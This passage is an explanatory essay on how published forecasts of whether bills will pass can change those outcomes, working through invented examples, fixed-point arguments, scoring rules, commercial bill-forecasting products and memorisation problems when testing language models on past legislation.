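# When forecasts of political outcomes change the outcomes they forecast

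## How a forecast can change what it predicts

A performative forecast is one that influences the outcome it predicts. Political forecasts are prone to this because political outcomes depend on people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect to happen. A forecast that a bill will probably pass can persuade its supporters that donating is worthwhile, or alarm its opponents into organising. Voters who hear that a candidate is far ahead can be drawn to her, or her own supporters can decide that she doesn't need their votes and stay home. Economists and sociologists have argued about such effects since the 1920s, and machine learning researchers began studying them in 2020 under the name performative prediction.

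The issue is hard to avoid for an AI adviser, a system whose forecasts a client uses to decide what to do. Jobst Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people consult such a system to be informed, and hence influenced, by its answer. On that view, influencing the client is part of the service, and the forecaster has to take that influence into account.

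### Two invented bills

A probability forecast gives an outcome a number from 0 (it cannot happen) to 1 (it is certain), often written as a percentage. If p is the forecast, the response function g(p) is the true chance of the outcome once p has been published. This function is flat for an eclipse, because a forecast doesn't change the chance of one. It may slope for a bill, since the bill's chance of passing may depend on the forecast.

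Take Bill A. Its supporters have money that they could put into a campaign, and they commit it with probability equal to the forecast, so that a forecast of 30% gives a 30% chance that the money arrives. With the money the bill passes 70% of the time; without it, 20%. Adding up the two routes to passage gives

g(p) = p × 0.70 + (1 − p) × 0.20 = 0.20 + 0.5p.

Bill B has opponents who watch the forecast. They mobilise with probability p. If they do, the bill passes 10% of the time, and if they stay at home it passes 60% of the time. Hence

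g(p) = p × 0.10 + (1 − p) × 0.60 = 0.60 − 0.5p.

| Forecast released | True chance, Bill A | True chance, Bill B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 100% | 70% | 10% |

Only the 40% row has the same number in every column. A forecast of 40% is correct for either bill after people have reacted to it, so it is a self-consistent forecast, or fixed point, which is a value of p for which g(p) = p. Solving that equation gives the same result. For Bill A, p = 0.20 + 0.5p, so 0.5p = 0.20 and p = 0.40. For Bill B, p = 0.60 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.60 and p = 0.40.

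Forecasts nonetheless affect the two bills in opposite ways. Raising the forecast for Bill A by ten points raises its chance of passing by five, so forecasts about it are self-fulfilling. The same rise for Bill B lowers its chance by five, so forecasts about it are self-defeating. These terms describe the direction of a forecast's effect, not its accuracy. An 80% forecast for Bill A makes it more likely to pass but is still twenty points too high. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, likewise warns that a self-fulfilling forecast makes an outcome more probable but does not guarantee it.

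The direction of the effect in a real contest depends on who reacts. *Price as Focal Point* predicts self-defeating effects where the favoured side's supporters stay home because a win looks inevitable, or where a very visible forecast mobilises the trailing side. Alfonso Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces the difference to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they expect everyone else to take. A donor who gives only to causes that others are backing is a tracker, and a voter who skips an election because her side will win without her is a hermit. Most campaigns presumably contain some of each, in which case the slope of g depends on the mixture.

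### Merton's prophecy

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He used it for a false belief about a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief come true. His main example was an invented bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour that it is insolvent leads some depositors to try to withdraw their money. Their queue frightens others, and the bank fails within two days. Merton noted that predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. He mentioned the opposite case, which he called the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote.

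Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the outset can be hard to apply. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was "really" violent beforehand. Biggs therefore asks what would have happened if the police had held a different belief and shown restraint, and he allows the original belief to be arbitrary as well as false. His test also applies to Bill A, whose chance of passage depends on what people hear. We can only compare its chance under one forecast with its chance under another, or with no forecast, and the response function records those comparisons.

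Biggs adds the condition that at least some participants must misunderstand what is happening and take the outcome as proof that the belief was true from the start. The case of Bill A doesn't require this mistake, because the bill's supporters can know that their money moves the vote.

Writers on AI often use these terms differently. An Alignment Forum post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, treats "self-fulfilling prophecy" and "fixed point" as synonyms. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) likewise calls a forecast self-fulfilling only if it causes itself to be correct, and self-defeating if it causes itself to be incorrect. By that usage, a 40% forecast for Bill B is self-fulfilling and an 80% forecast for Bill A is self-defeating, the reverse of the labels above.

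### Can a public forecast be right?

Twenty years before Merton's essay, the economist Oskar Morgenstern held that any economic forecast with authority and reach would set off activity that changed the outcome, and that this necessarily invalidated the forecast (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

In 1954, Herbert Simon considered election forecasts, which may produce a bandwagon effect, where voters join the predicted winner, or an underdog effect, where they rally to the predicted loser. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, published the same year, Grunberg and Modigliani considered the price of a commodity whose suppliers read price forecasts. They distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps to herself, from a public one, and asked when a public prediction could alter events and still come true.

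Suppose supporters keep their money and opponents stay at home when they hear no forecast. Then the correct private forecast is 20% for Bill A and 60% for Bill B. If the forecaster publishes those numbers, both will be wrong, because Bill A's chance rises to 30% and Bill B's falls to 30%. Morgenstern was right that publishing a forecast can make it wrong, but a forecaster who expects the reaction can publish 40% instead.

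The 1954 papers showed that such a number exists whenever the response function is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. For a single probability, the proof needs only the intermediate value theorem of school calculus:

1. Consider the gap between the true chance and the forecast, g(p) − p.
2. At a forecast of 0 the gap cannot be negative, because no chance is below 0. For Bill A it is 0.20 and for Bill B it is 0.60.
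3. At a forecast of 1 the gap cannot be positive, because no chance is above 1. For Bill A it is −0.30 and for Bill B it is −0.90.
4. If g is continuous, the gap changes without jumps as p goes from 0 to 1. To get from zero or above to zero or below, it must equal zero somewhere.
5. Where the gap is zero, g(p) = p, and the forecast is right.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's version of the argument with a drawing exercise. A person marks a point on the left edge of a square and another on the right edge, then joins them without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The line has to touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where forecast and outcome are equal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts made of several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of four candidates.

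The argument holds whichever way people react to a forecast, so it covers self-defeating forecasts as well as self-fulfilling ones. Three decades later, Emile Grunberg (1986) still maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public prediction.

A forecaster can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera notes that in the 1954 price model the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far suppliers will believe her, and that each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. If Bill A's supporters discount the forecast and commit with probability p/2, the response function becomes 0.20 + 0.25p and the self-consistent forecast drops from 40% to about 27%. A forecaster who expects full belief will publish 40%, and the true chance will then be 30%. If Bill B's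 opponents discount the forecast in the same way, the self-consistent forecast rises to 48%.

Palacio-Vera offers a partial solution. In his model, people revise their expectations after each error. If hermits make up a significant share of the group, a forecaster can make a correct public forecast even without knowing how far people believe her. If nearly everyone is a tracker, her credibility becomes the main obstacle. The solution depends on repetition, though, and a legislature may vote on a given bill only once.

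Critics have also attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that several challenges to the mathematics have failed, but that some authors, including Richard Henshel in 1995, think the result rarely applies because smooth reactions are so unlike social life. John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices.

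Barrow's objection is strong against yes-or-no forecasts. If "it will pass" always leads to defeat and "it will fail" always leads to passage, neither forecast can be right. The objection is weaker against probabilities. Bill A's supporters face an all-or-nothing choice, but the chance that they commit rises smoothly with the forecast, and so does the bill's chance of passing. A large electorate behaves similarly if its members have different tipping points, because a one-point change in the forecast then changes only a few members' decisions. The objection is more worrying when a single client or small committee has a fixed rule for when to act.

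Smoothness at the level of individuals may not guarantee that a correct forecast exists either. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

### When reactions jump

Suppose the supporters of another bill commit money only if the forecast gives it at least a 50% chance of passing. The bill has an 80% chance of passing with the money and a 20% chance without it. A forecast of 20% is correct because it leads the supporters to withhold the money. A forecast of 80% would also be correct, because they would then commit it. The forecaster can therefore give either forecast from the same facts about the bill, and her choice determines which probability is true.

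The roles can also be reversed, so that opponents mobilise only if the forecast is above 50%. The bill passes 20% of the time if they mobilise and 80% of the time if they do not. No forecast is right, because any forecast up to and including 50% produces an 80% chance of passage and any higher forecast produces a 20% chance. Boeken and colleagues give an epidemic version, in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and the distancing always works. The outbreak therefore happens if the forecast is one half or lower and is prevented if it is higher.

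Smoothing the jump makes a correct forecast possible again. If the probability that opponents mobilise rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at a forecast of 55%, the response function slopes steeply down between those points and crosses the diagonal at exactly 50%. But a forecast just one point away from 50% is wrong by seven points, since a forecast of 51% leads to a true chance of 44%, and a forecast of 49% to one of 56%.

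With the same smoothing, the supporters' bill still has more than one self-consistent forecast. 20% and 80% remain, and 50% becomes a third, though it is unstable because announcing 51% instead would raise the true chance to 56%. Heitzig describes a start-up company with this pattern. Investors read the forecast of its success, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced, though 0.8 is similarly unstable. Continuity thus guarantees at least one correct forecast but does not limit how many there are, and an adviser that picks among several is making a decision it was not asked to make.

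When no single forecast would be correct, a forecaster can choose between forecasts at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Juan Carlos Perdomo, 2025) proved that a forecaster who does this can always find forecasts that match outcomes in a demanding statistical sense, and find them efficiently, even if a small change in the forecast causes a jump in reactions. Suppose the opponents with the sharp threshold face many similar bills, and the forecaster announces 51% for a random 49% or so of them and 50% for the rest. Bills in the 51% group pass 20% of the time and the others 80% of the time, so about half pass overall, which matches her average forecast. But her forecast for any individual bill is about thirty points off, so the method suits someone who forecasts thousands of similar cases better than someone advising on one vote.

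### Grading a forecast

One standard for judging a forecaster over many cases is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the bills to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of passing, about 60% pass. Calibration is a minimum requirement. If 40% of all bills pass, someone who gives every bill a 40% chance is calibrated but hasn't identified which bills are more likely to pass. Perdomo shows that performative forecasts can have an extreme form of this defect, in which they are perfectly calibrated but explain none of the differences between outcomes.

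A scoring rule grades each probability forecast once the outcome is known. The most familiar is the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with passage counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% costs (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bill passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Now suppose that the forecaster believes the chance is 60%. Her expected loss from saying 70% is

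0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25,

while saying 60% would give 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Any departure from 60% costs her something. A rule with this property, under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, is a proper scoring rule.

The calculation held the chance at 60% whatever she said. Boeken and colleagues trace that assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, which explicitly stated that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. It fails for a performative forecast, because changing the forecast also changes the chance. A forecast is called performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better with the chance held at the level the current forecast produced. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under a strictly proper rule (one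 where only the true belief gets the best score), a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. Performative optimality is a different standard, which requires the lowest loss when each possible forecast is scored against the outcomes it would itself bring about.

### What a track record can hide

In the earlier example, supporters commit if the forecast is 50% or more. Across many such bills, a forecaster who always said 80% would see 80% pass, but if she had always said 20%, only 20% would have passed. Either way, her forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier loss of 0.16. Anyone who saw only one of these records would conclude that she had judged the legislature well. Merton called this a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning.

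The record can be just as unfair to a forecaster whose forecast turns out wrong. Suppose she publishes 60% for Bill B, which would have been correct if she had kept it private. Publishing it lowers the bill's chance of passing to 30%, and her expected loss is 0.30. If she had published 40%, her expected loss would have been 0.24. But the 60% forecast was more useful to the opponents who hired her, because it left the bill with a 30% chance of passing instead of 40%.

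Both problems are sharper in medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One flags patients likely to be readmitted soon after discharge. If staff follow up and keep these patients well, the warnings look like false alarms. The other model estimates the risk of death. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the estimate look accurate.

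Biggs stresses that participants often cannot tell a belief that shaped events from one that merely anticipated them, because beliefs that simply follow the facts are so common. The strongest evidence comes from changing beliefs at random and observing the outcomes. In the 1960s, psychologists told teachers that certain randomly chosen pupils had unusual potential, then compared those pupils with their classmates at the end of the year. A forecaster who released 40% for every bill like Bill A would build up a faultless record, but nobody could learn from it that her forecasts had any effect. If she instead released 20% for some of these bills and 60% for others, at random, about 30% of the first group and 50% of the second would pass, and her forecasts would have caused the difference.

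## Building a forecast of whether a bill will pass

We knew the chances of passing for bills A and B, but somebody has to estimate them for a real bill, usually from what happened to thousands of earlier bills. A modeller records whether each earlier bill passed (the label) and describes the bill with a set of measurements (the features), such as its wording, its sponsor's party and the committee that received it. A statistical program learns which features are associated with passing, and uses a new bill's features to estimate the probability that it will pass.

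Before any of that, the modeller has to choose what to predict. "Passing" can mean leaving committee, reaching a vote of the full chamber, winning that vote or becoming law, and one bill can have very different chances at each stage. The website 535.fyi, which publishes forecasts for the US Congress, estimates the stages separately and multiplies them. In 535.fyi's *H.R. 1163 — Prove It Act*, the bill has a 38% chance of reaching a floor vote in the House, a 97% chance of passing if the vote takes place, and a 27% chance of surviving the Senate and the President after that. Its chance of becoming law is therefore

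0.38 × 0.97 × 0.27 ≈ 0.10.

A forecaster should answer 97% if a client asks whether the House would back the bill, and 10% if the client asks whether it will become law.

The date of the forecast matters too, because a bill gathers cosponsors, amendments and committee votes as it advances. Those later facts make the outcome easier to predict, so a model that uses them will score better than one that uses only what people knew on the day the bill was introduced.

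### Nay's model of Congress

*Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) models only whether a bill survives committee. Adding the bill's contents to a model based on features of the sponsor and the committee significantly reduced the prediction error. *Congress's Magic Words* (2012), a political scientist's summary of the work in The Monkey Cage, makes the stronger claim that the sponsor's identity adds surprisingly little once the words are known. Bills containing spending-related words, including "authorize", were more likely to survive.

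Far fewer bills become law than survive committee. In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, Nay (2016) tried to forecast which of the 68,863 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015 would become law. Of these, 2,513 did. His method had five steps.

1. He divided the bills by Congress, each of which lasts two years. To forecast the Congress of 2001–2003 he trained the model only on earlier ones, going back to 1993. He then moved forward one Congress and repeated the exercise, seven times in all, so that the model never trained on bills from the Congress it was forecasting or any later one.
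2. He turned words into numbers with word2vec, a program that learns to predict a word from its neighbours and, as a by-product, places words of similar meaning close together. He trained one such language model on bills that had become law and another on bills that had failed.
3. He scored every sentence of a new bill under both language models. Bayes' rule combined the two scores with the past enactment rate in that chamber. Suppose the rate is 4%, and a sentence is three times as likely under the "enacted" model as under the "failed" one. The odds rise from 4:96 to 12:96, and the probability from 4% to about 11%. The average over all sentences is the text forecast.
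4. He added context: the share of the chamber that belonged to the sponsor's party, the sponsor's years of service and committee posts, the number of cosponsors, the month, the subject and the length of the bill.
5. He gave these features to three different learning methods. Two of them build large collections of decision trees, and the third is a form of logistic regression. A final regression learned how much weight to put on each method's forecast.

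Nay ran the experiment with text alone, context alone and both together, first with the earliest version of each bill and then with the latest. His baseline used the past enactment rate of each bill's chamber as the forecast. The table shows the average Brier loss and, in brackets, the improvement on the baseline, which had a loss of 0.035.

| Features | At introduction | With the latest data |
|---|---|---|
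| Text only | 0.035 (0%) | 0.027 (23%) |
| Context only | 0.031 (11%) | 0.028 (20%) |
| Text and context | 0.029 (17%) | 0.021 (40%) |

On the day a bill was introduced, a model that used only its text gave no better probabilities than the base rate, but it was somewhat useful for ranking bills. Given a random enacted bill and a random failed one, it gave the enacted bill the higher forecast about 76% of the time, compared with 58% for the baseline. Such a model could help someone choose which fifty bills to read first, but it would not suit someone who needs to multiply the probability by a sum of money.

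The much better results in the right-hand column overstate how useful the model is for early decisions. The text of 87% of the bills never changed after introduction, because they got no further, so a revised text is itself a sign that a bill is moving. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act began as a short measure on housing taxes for members of the armed services, and Nay's model gave it a 23% chance. By the time the forecast had risen to 60%, the bill was 906 pages long and close to enactment. A client who must decide in March whether to pay for a campaign doesn't have the text that Congress will vote on in December, so the left-hand column is the relevant one for her.

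### Beating the base rate

Only 3.6% of the bills in Nay's data were enacted, so a program that always predicted failure would be right about 96.4% of the time but would miss every bill that became law. Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare, and a buyer can't judge a model described as "95% accurate" without knowing how often the more common outcome occurs.

Brier loss takes the probabilities into account, but it also needs a comparison. If a share q of bills pass, giving every bill the forecast q costs q(1 − q) on average. For Nay's bills that is 0.0365 × 0.9635, or about 0.035. For a collection of bills that pass 40% of the time, as Bill A does when the forecaster publishes 40%, it is 0.24. A loss of 0.035 would thus be superb for the second group and is worth nothing for the first. Forecasters often report the proportional improvement instead, called the skill score:

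skill = 1 − (model's loss ÷ base-rate loss).

A score of 0 means no improvement on the base rate, and 1 means perfect foresight. Nay's full model scored about 0.17 at introduction.

Enactment still seems hard to forecast after a decade of further work. 535.fyi's *Track record* (2026) describes models that the site trained on about 935,000 snapshots of bills and 2.4 million votes by members. Like Nay, the site trained on earlier Congresses and tested on the next, repeating this five times. It reports skill scores of 0.66 to 0.76 for predicting individual members' votes, but only 0.09 to 0.13 for predicting whether a bill would become law. These figures aren't directly comparable with Nay's, since the periods and the dates of the forecasts differ. But they suggest that the hard part is predicting whether a bill will get a vote and then pass the other chamber, since members' votes are fairly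 predictable.

A low calibration error can also be misleading. 535.fyi reports an expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, of at most 0.004 for enactment, but giving every bill the base rate would also produce a tiny error. For Senate votes, where the outcomes are less lopsided, the site reports an error of 0.028 over the long run but 0.06 to 0.09 within a single Congress.

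Most of Nay's forecasts were likewise close to 0% or 100%. The bills a client might want to spend money on are presumably the contested ones in between, and a model's average performance over tens of thousands of hopeless bills is a poor measure of how well it forecasts contested ones. A buyer should ask to see calibration for that middle range separately, including how many bills had forecasts between 40% and 60% and how many of those passed.

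Scoring each outcome separately can show the same weakness. *Predicting and Analyzing Law-Making in Kenya* (2020) used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Its simple models scored 0.86 on bills that failed but only 0.41 on bills that became law.

### Fifty state legislatures

Yano and her co-authors had written that building clean databases for many legislatures "seems insurmountable". For *How Predictable is Your State* (2018), Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle collected just over a million bills from the 50 states and Washington, D.C. All three worked for FiscalNote, a company that sells information about legislation.

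The team labeled a bill a success if it passed its first chamber or received a recorded floor vote, even if it never became law. On average, 41% of bills got that far, but the rate was below 15% in New Jersey and Massachusetts and about 75% in Colorado and Arkansas. Because the legislatures differ so much, the team built separate models for each chamber of each state.

The baseline, which guessed the more common outcome in each state, was right 68% of the time on average. Accuracy was 73% with text alone and 76% with sponsors alone. Committee and other bill features, without text or sponsors, gave 81%. All the non-text features together gave 85%, and adding the text raised accuracy to 86%. The "18%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the gain of 18 percentage points from 68% to 86%. When Eidelman and colleagues also gave the models later events, such as amendments and committee votes,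 accuracy rose to 94%.

Text added just over one point to what the context supplied. Despite the apparent contradiction, this may be compatible with the earlier finding that sponsors add little once the words are known. Eidelman and colleagues used only each bill's title and official description, about 35 words from documents that averaged 11,000 words. They also predicted a different stage in different legislatures.

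The testing method is a greater concern. Eidelman and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the bills into ten groups and tests the model on each group after training it on the other nine. Unless the bills are grouped by date, the model trains partly on bills that came after the ones it is forecasting. It could learn from 2016 bills which party controlled a chamber's agenda in 2015. Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues rejected random splitting for this reason in *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (2025) and tested their model on later votes than those it was trained on.

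One system uses over five million individual voting records from Canada, Israel, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It predicts each member's vote from features such as seniority, the wording of the bill and whether the member belongs to the governing side, then adds up the predictions to forecast the majority's decision. It correctly predicted the outcome of 82% to 84% of bills, depending on the country. How good that is depends on how many of the bills passed, since predicting passage every time would do as well in a parliament that approves 84% of the bills it votes on. The system also forecasts only bills that have reached a vote, which most bills in Congress never do.

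### What the commercial products offer

Lobbyists and companies can now buy such forecasts by subscription. What follows comes from the vendors' own descriptions, which are partly advertisements.

LexisNexis sells Legislative Outlook as part of State Net, its service for tracking bills. The product forecasts whether a bill will pass its next stage, with separate models for Congress, each state and each chamber. The models use more than 40 factors, including the party balance, the author's leadership position and past success, the committee and its past passage rates, and the bill's current stage. Subscribers see a band instead of a number: Low (under 40%), Medium (40% to 60%) or High (above 60%). They also see the share of all bills at the same stage that passed in the previous session.

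That last figure is useful because it shows the client the base rate. LexisNexis says its forecasts were right more than 80% of the time in 2018, but it gives no base rate for comparison. At a stage where only 10% of bills pass, a forecaster who marked every bill "Low" would be right 90% of the time. It also isn't obvious what would count as a correct "Medium" forecast.

In a separate note, LexisNexis says the forecasts don't account for the bill's text (except for what the choice of committee implies about its subject), votes, the sponsor's political intent, or whether the legislature is busy with other priorities. The company advises subscribers to combine the forecast with their own judgment of a bill's merits and support. This is sensible advice, because a lobbyist may well know, for example, that a sponsor introduced a bill only to please a constituent.

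The bands can also make clients react abruptly to a small change in a forecast. Moving a bill from 39% to 41% changes its label from Low to Medium. If clients act on the label, their reaction jumps at 40%, and a self-consistent forecast is no longer guaranteed to exist, because that guarantee depended on smooth reactions. Bill A's self-consistent forecast is 40%, exactly on the boundary between the two bands.

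*Bill Forecasts in PolicyNote* (Stowe, 2025), written for FiscalNote, describes how the company's product, PolicyNote, scores bills. Each bill gets two scores per chamber, one for its chance of reaching the floor and one for its chance of passing once there. The first score depends on sponsors, timing and committees, and the second on past votes and relationships between legislators. Unlike its competitor, PolicyNote also uses bill texts, amendments, voting records, demographics, public sentiment on the issue and other organisations' policy ratings. According to Stowe, backing from the majority party is among the strongest influences.

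The scores update automatically as a bill progresses. They can also change when nothing happens, because a long delay in committee suggests the bill is less likely to pass. Subscribers can look up earlier scores. FiscalNote recommends using the forecasts to set priorities and allocate resources, so it expects clients to act on them.

### When a language model remembers the result

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can make a forecast without any of this preparation. The user supplies the bill's text and asks for the probability that it will pass. But these forecasts are hard to test on past bills, because the model's training data probably included those bills and news of their outcomes.

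Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, call this problem training leakage. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, the short official descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016. It correctly predicted whether a bill passed the House 91.2% of the time, and the Senate 92.5% of the time. When they gave it only the first half of each description and asked for the rest, it produced the missing half word for word for 344 bills, which is strong evidence that the descriptions were in its training data.

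Telling the model to ignore anything that happened after a bill was introduced made little difference, because an instruction doesn't remove information from a model. It still completed 330 descriptions exactly and predicted outcomes accurately.

The experiment shows that the text had leaked, but it is weaker evidence that the outcomes had. A model can memorize a bill's description without learning whether the bill passed. Only 7.4% of these bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% and 94.0% of the time, slightly better than GPT-4o. A safer conclusion is that nobody can tell how much of such a score comes from foresight rather than memory. Ludwig and colleagues compare this problem to omitted-variable bias in a regression. The score is misleading when the test bills are more likely than others to have been in the training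 data and the model does better on bills it was trained on.

Their main remedy for anyone forecasting future bills is to use a model with fixed, published weights and test it only on documents that appeared after the weights were published. They warn that companies don't disclose the training data of closed models and may keep adjusting them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) is more permissive about closed models such as GPT-5. It relies on the developers' stated cutoff dates and keeps only questions that resolve at least 30 days later.

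Either rule is slow to apply to bills. A bill's success is known as soon as it becomes law, but a bill that never gets a vote doesn't officially fail until the Congress ends, up to two years after its introduction. A test on only the bills decided so far would therefore overrepresent successes. Waiting until the Congress ends avoids this, but by then the developer has probably replaced the model. As of June 2026, 535.fyi had not yet been able to score any of its live forecasts.

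Several recent projects use language models to imitate individual legislators. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) simulated members of the House and predicted their recorded votes in the Congresses of 2021–2023 and 2023–2025. It built their profiles partly from Wikipedia pages from March 2024, after many of the votes had taken place, so the profiles could reflect the votes being predicted. In *Toward A Digital Twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues had a language model write posts in the style of each member and used the posts to predict votes. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions* (2026) cites an F1 score of 0.793 for the European Parliament, averaged over the possible votes with more weight on the common ones. All three concern how members vote, which was already the easier part of forecasting whether a bill will pass.

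*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing forecasts of whether a bill will pass. It uses 99 bills on artificial intelligence, of which 38 had passed and 61 had failed. It scores each method by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that the method correctly identifies. A method that always predicts failure scores 0.50, however few bills pass.

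| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only whether the bill is a US federal one | 0.86 |
| Language model with the bill's text | 0.80 |
| Language model with text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Several language-model agents, then a synthesis | 0.96 |

In predicting whether a federal AI bill would pass, a one-line rule did better than a language model that had the bill's text. The rule works because these bills almost never pass. Of the 558 that Le and colleagues identified over six Congresses, 14 became law. The language model still did worse than the rule when it was told that rate.

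The two higher scores are less reliable. The agents' score depends on models whose training ended after 64% of the bills had been decided. In a sample from 50 policies, the team found that 229 of the 289 earlier events it kept came from analyses published after the date of the bill. Someone who writes about a bill afterwards knows the outcome and may select events that seem to have led to it. The team removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the models' input, but acknowledges that subtler clues could remain.

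Language models may still be able to forecast legislation. The newest ones are far more capable than most of those in these tests, and a model that can read an entire bill and follow its progress should be able to use information that Nay's sentence-by-sentence scores missed. But someone building an adviser can't treat a high score on old bills as evidence that a model can forecast new ones. The same caution applies to courts. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) found that conventional measures overstated how well four leading models forecast Supreme Court decisions.

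### The lobbying inside the labels

The label records whether a bill passed after everyone had finished trying to influence it, so it includes the effects of any money supporters spent and any organising opponents did. This problem is special to this subject, and a modeller can still have it after beating the base rate, testing on later sessions and keeping the answers out of the training data.

When a model doesn't account for lobbying, its estimate of a feature's effect includes the effect of the lobbying that tends to accompany that feature. For example, if donors prefer bills whose sponsors belong to the majority party, part of the advantage the model attributes to those sponsors comes from the donors' money. If opponents concentrate on the same bills because they see them as a threat, the model will underestimate the advantage. Nay warns that the effects he estimated are not causal.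 The predictions can still be accurate as long as donors and opponents keep behaving as they did before.

Published forecasts can change how lobbyists behave. Nay's data end in early 2015 and reflect the ordinary lobbying of those years. In a legislature where many lobbyists subscribe to forecasts, the record of which bills passed may also reflect lobbying that the forecasts prompted. A new model trained on that record would then learn partly from the effects of earlier forecasts.

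Suppose an archive contains many bills like Bill A. Half date from before any forecasts existed, and 20% of those passed. The other half date from years when a forecaster published 40% for each of them, and 40% of those passed. If the features don't distinguish the two periods, a new model will learn the average, 30%. That is wrong for both periods. It is also wrong for future bills, because publishing 30% makes the true chance 35%. The error is larger for bills like Bill B. They passed 60% of the time without a forecast and 40% of the time with one, so the model learns 50%, and publishing that number lowers the true chance to 35%.

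A model trained only on the recent years would give both bills a 40% chance, and a test on the next session would reveal no problem as long as the forecaster kept publishing that number. But a client could not learn from the model that, without a forecast, Bill A's chance is 20% and Bill B's is 60%. Repeated retraining on outcomes the forecaster has influenced is a separate question.

Adding lobbying records to the features only partly helps. When a member introduces a bill, much of the lobbying on it has not happened yet. A disclosure form may also show that a company paid someone to work on a bill, but not whether the company decided to do so after reading a forecast. To distinguish lobbying prompted by a forecast from lobbying the client had already planned, the modeller needs a record of which forecast each client received, when it arrived, and what the client had planned to do before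 reading it.

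## Tracing how a bill forecast changes lobbying

To keep such a record, the modeller has to know which decisions to look for. A forecast can change a vote only if somebody reads it and acts differently, and that action alters the bill's chances. The slope of the response function is the forecast's effect on the decision multiplied by the decision's effect on the result. For Bill A, each extra point in the forecast makes supporters one point more likely to spend the money, and the money adds 50 points to the bill's chances, so the slope is 1 × 0.50 = 0.50. If the supporters ignored forecasts, or if their money made no difference, the slope would be zero.

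### Who reads the forecast and what they decide

A table mapping the first link lists everyone who might see the forecast, the decision each of them faces, and how that decision affects the bill. Its last column shows which way we might expect the bill's chance of passing to move if the forecast rises.

| Reader | Decision | What it does to the bill | Effect of a higher forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
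| Group that supports the bill | Whether to pay for a campaign | Raises its chance | Up if the bill had looked hopeless, down if it now looks safe |
| Group that opposes the bill | Whether to pay for a campaign | Lowers its chance | Down if the bill had looked hopeless, up if it now looks unstoppable |
| Legislator who favours it | How much staff time to give it | Wins cosponsors, amendments and deals | Up |
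| Undecided legislator | Which way to vote | Adds or removes a vote | Up if she likes to be on the winning side |
| Party or committee leader | Whether to schedule it | Allows or prevents a vote | Up, unless the leader wants the bill to fail |

The paying readers are mostly lobbyists and companies, but they can pass the forecast on to others. Stowe suggests that PolicyNote's subscribers use forecasts in their internal updates, where whoever controls the budget would see them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, describe lobbyists giving friendly legislators' offices head counts and the names of wavering members, and say that sponsors and leaders find this especially useful. A forecast sold only to lobbyists may therefore reach a committee chair.

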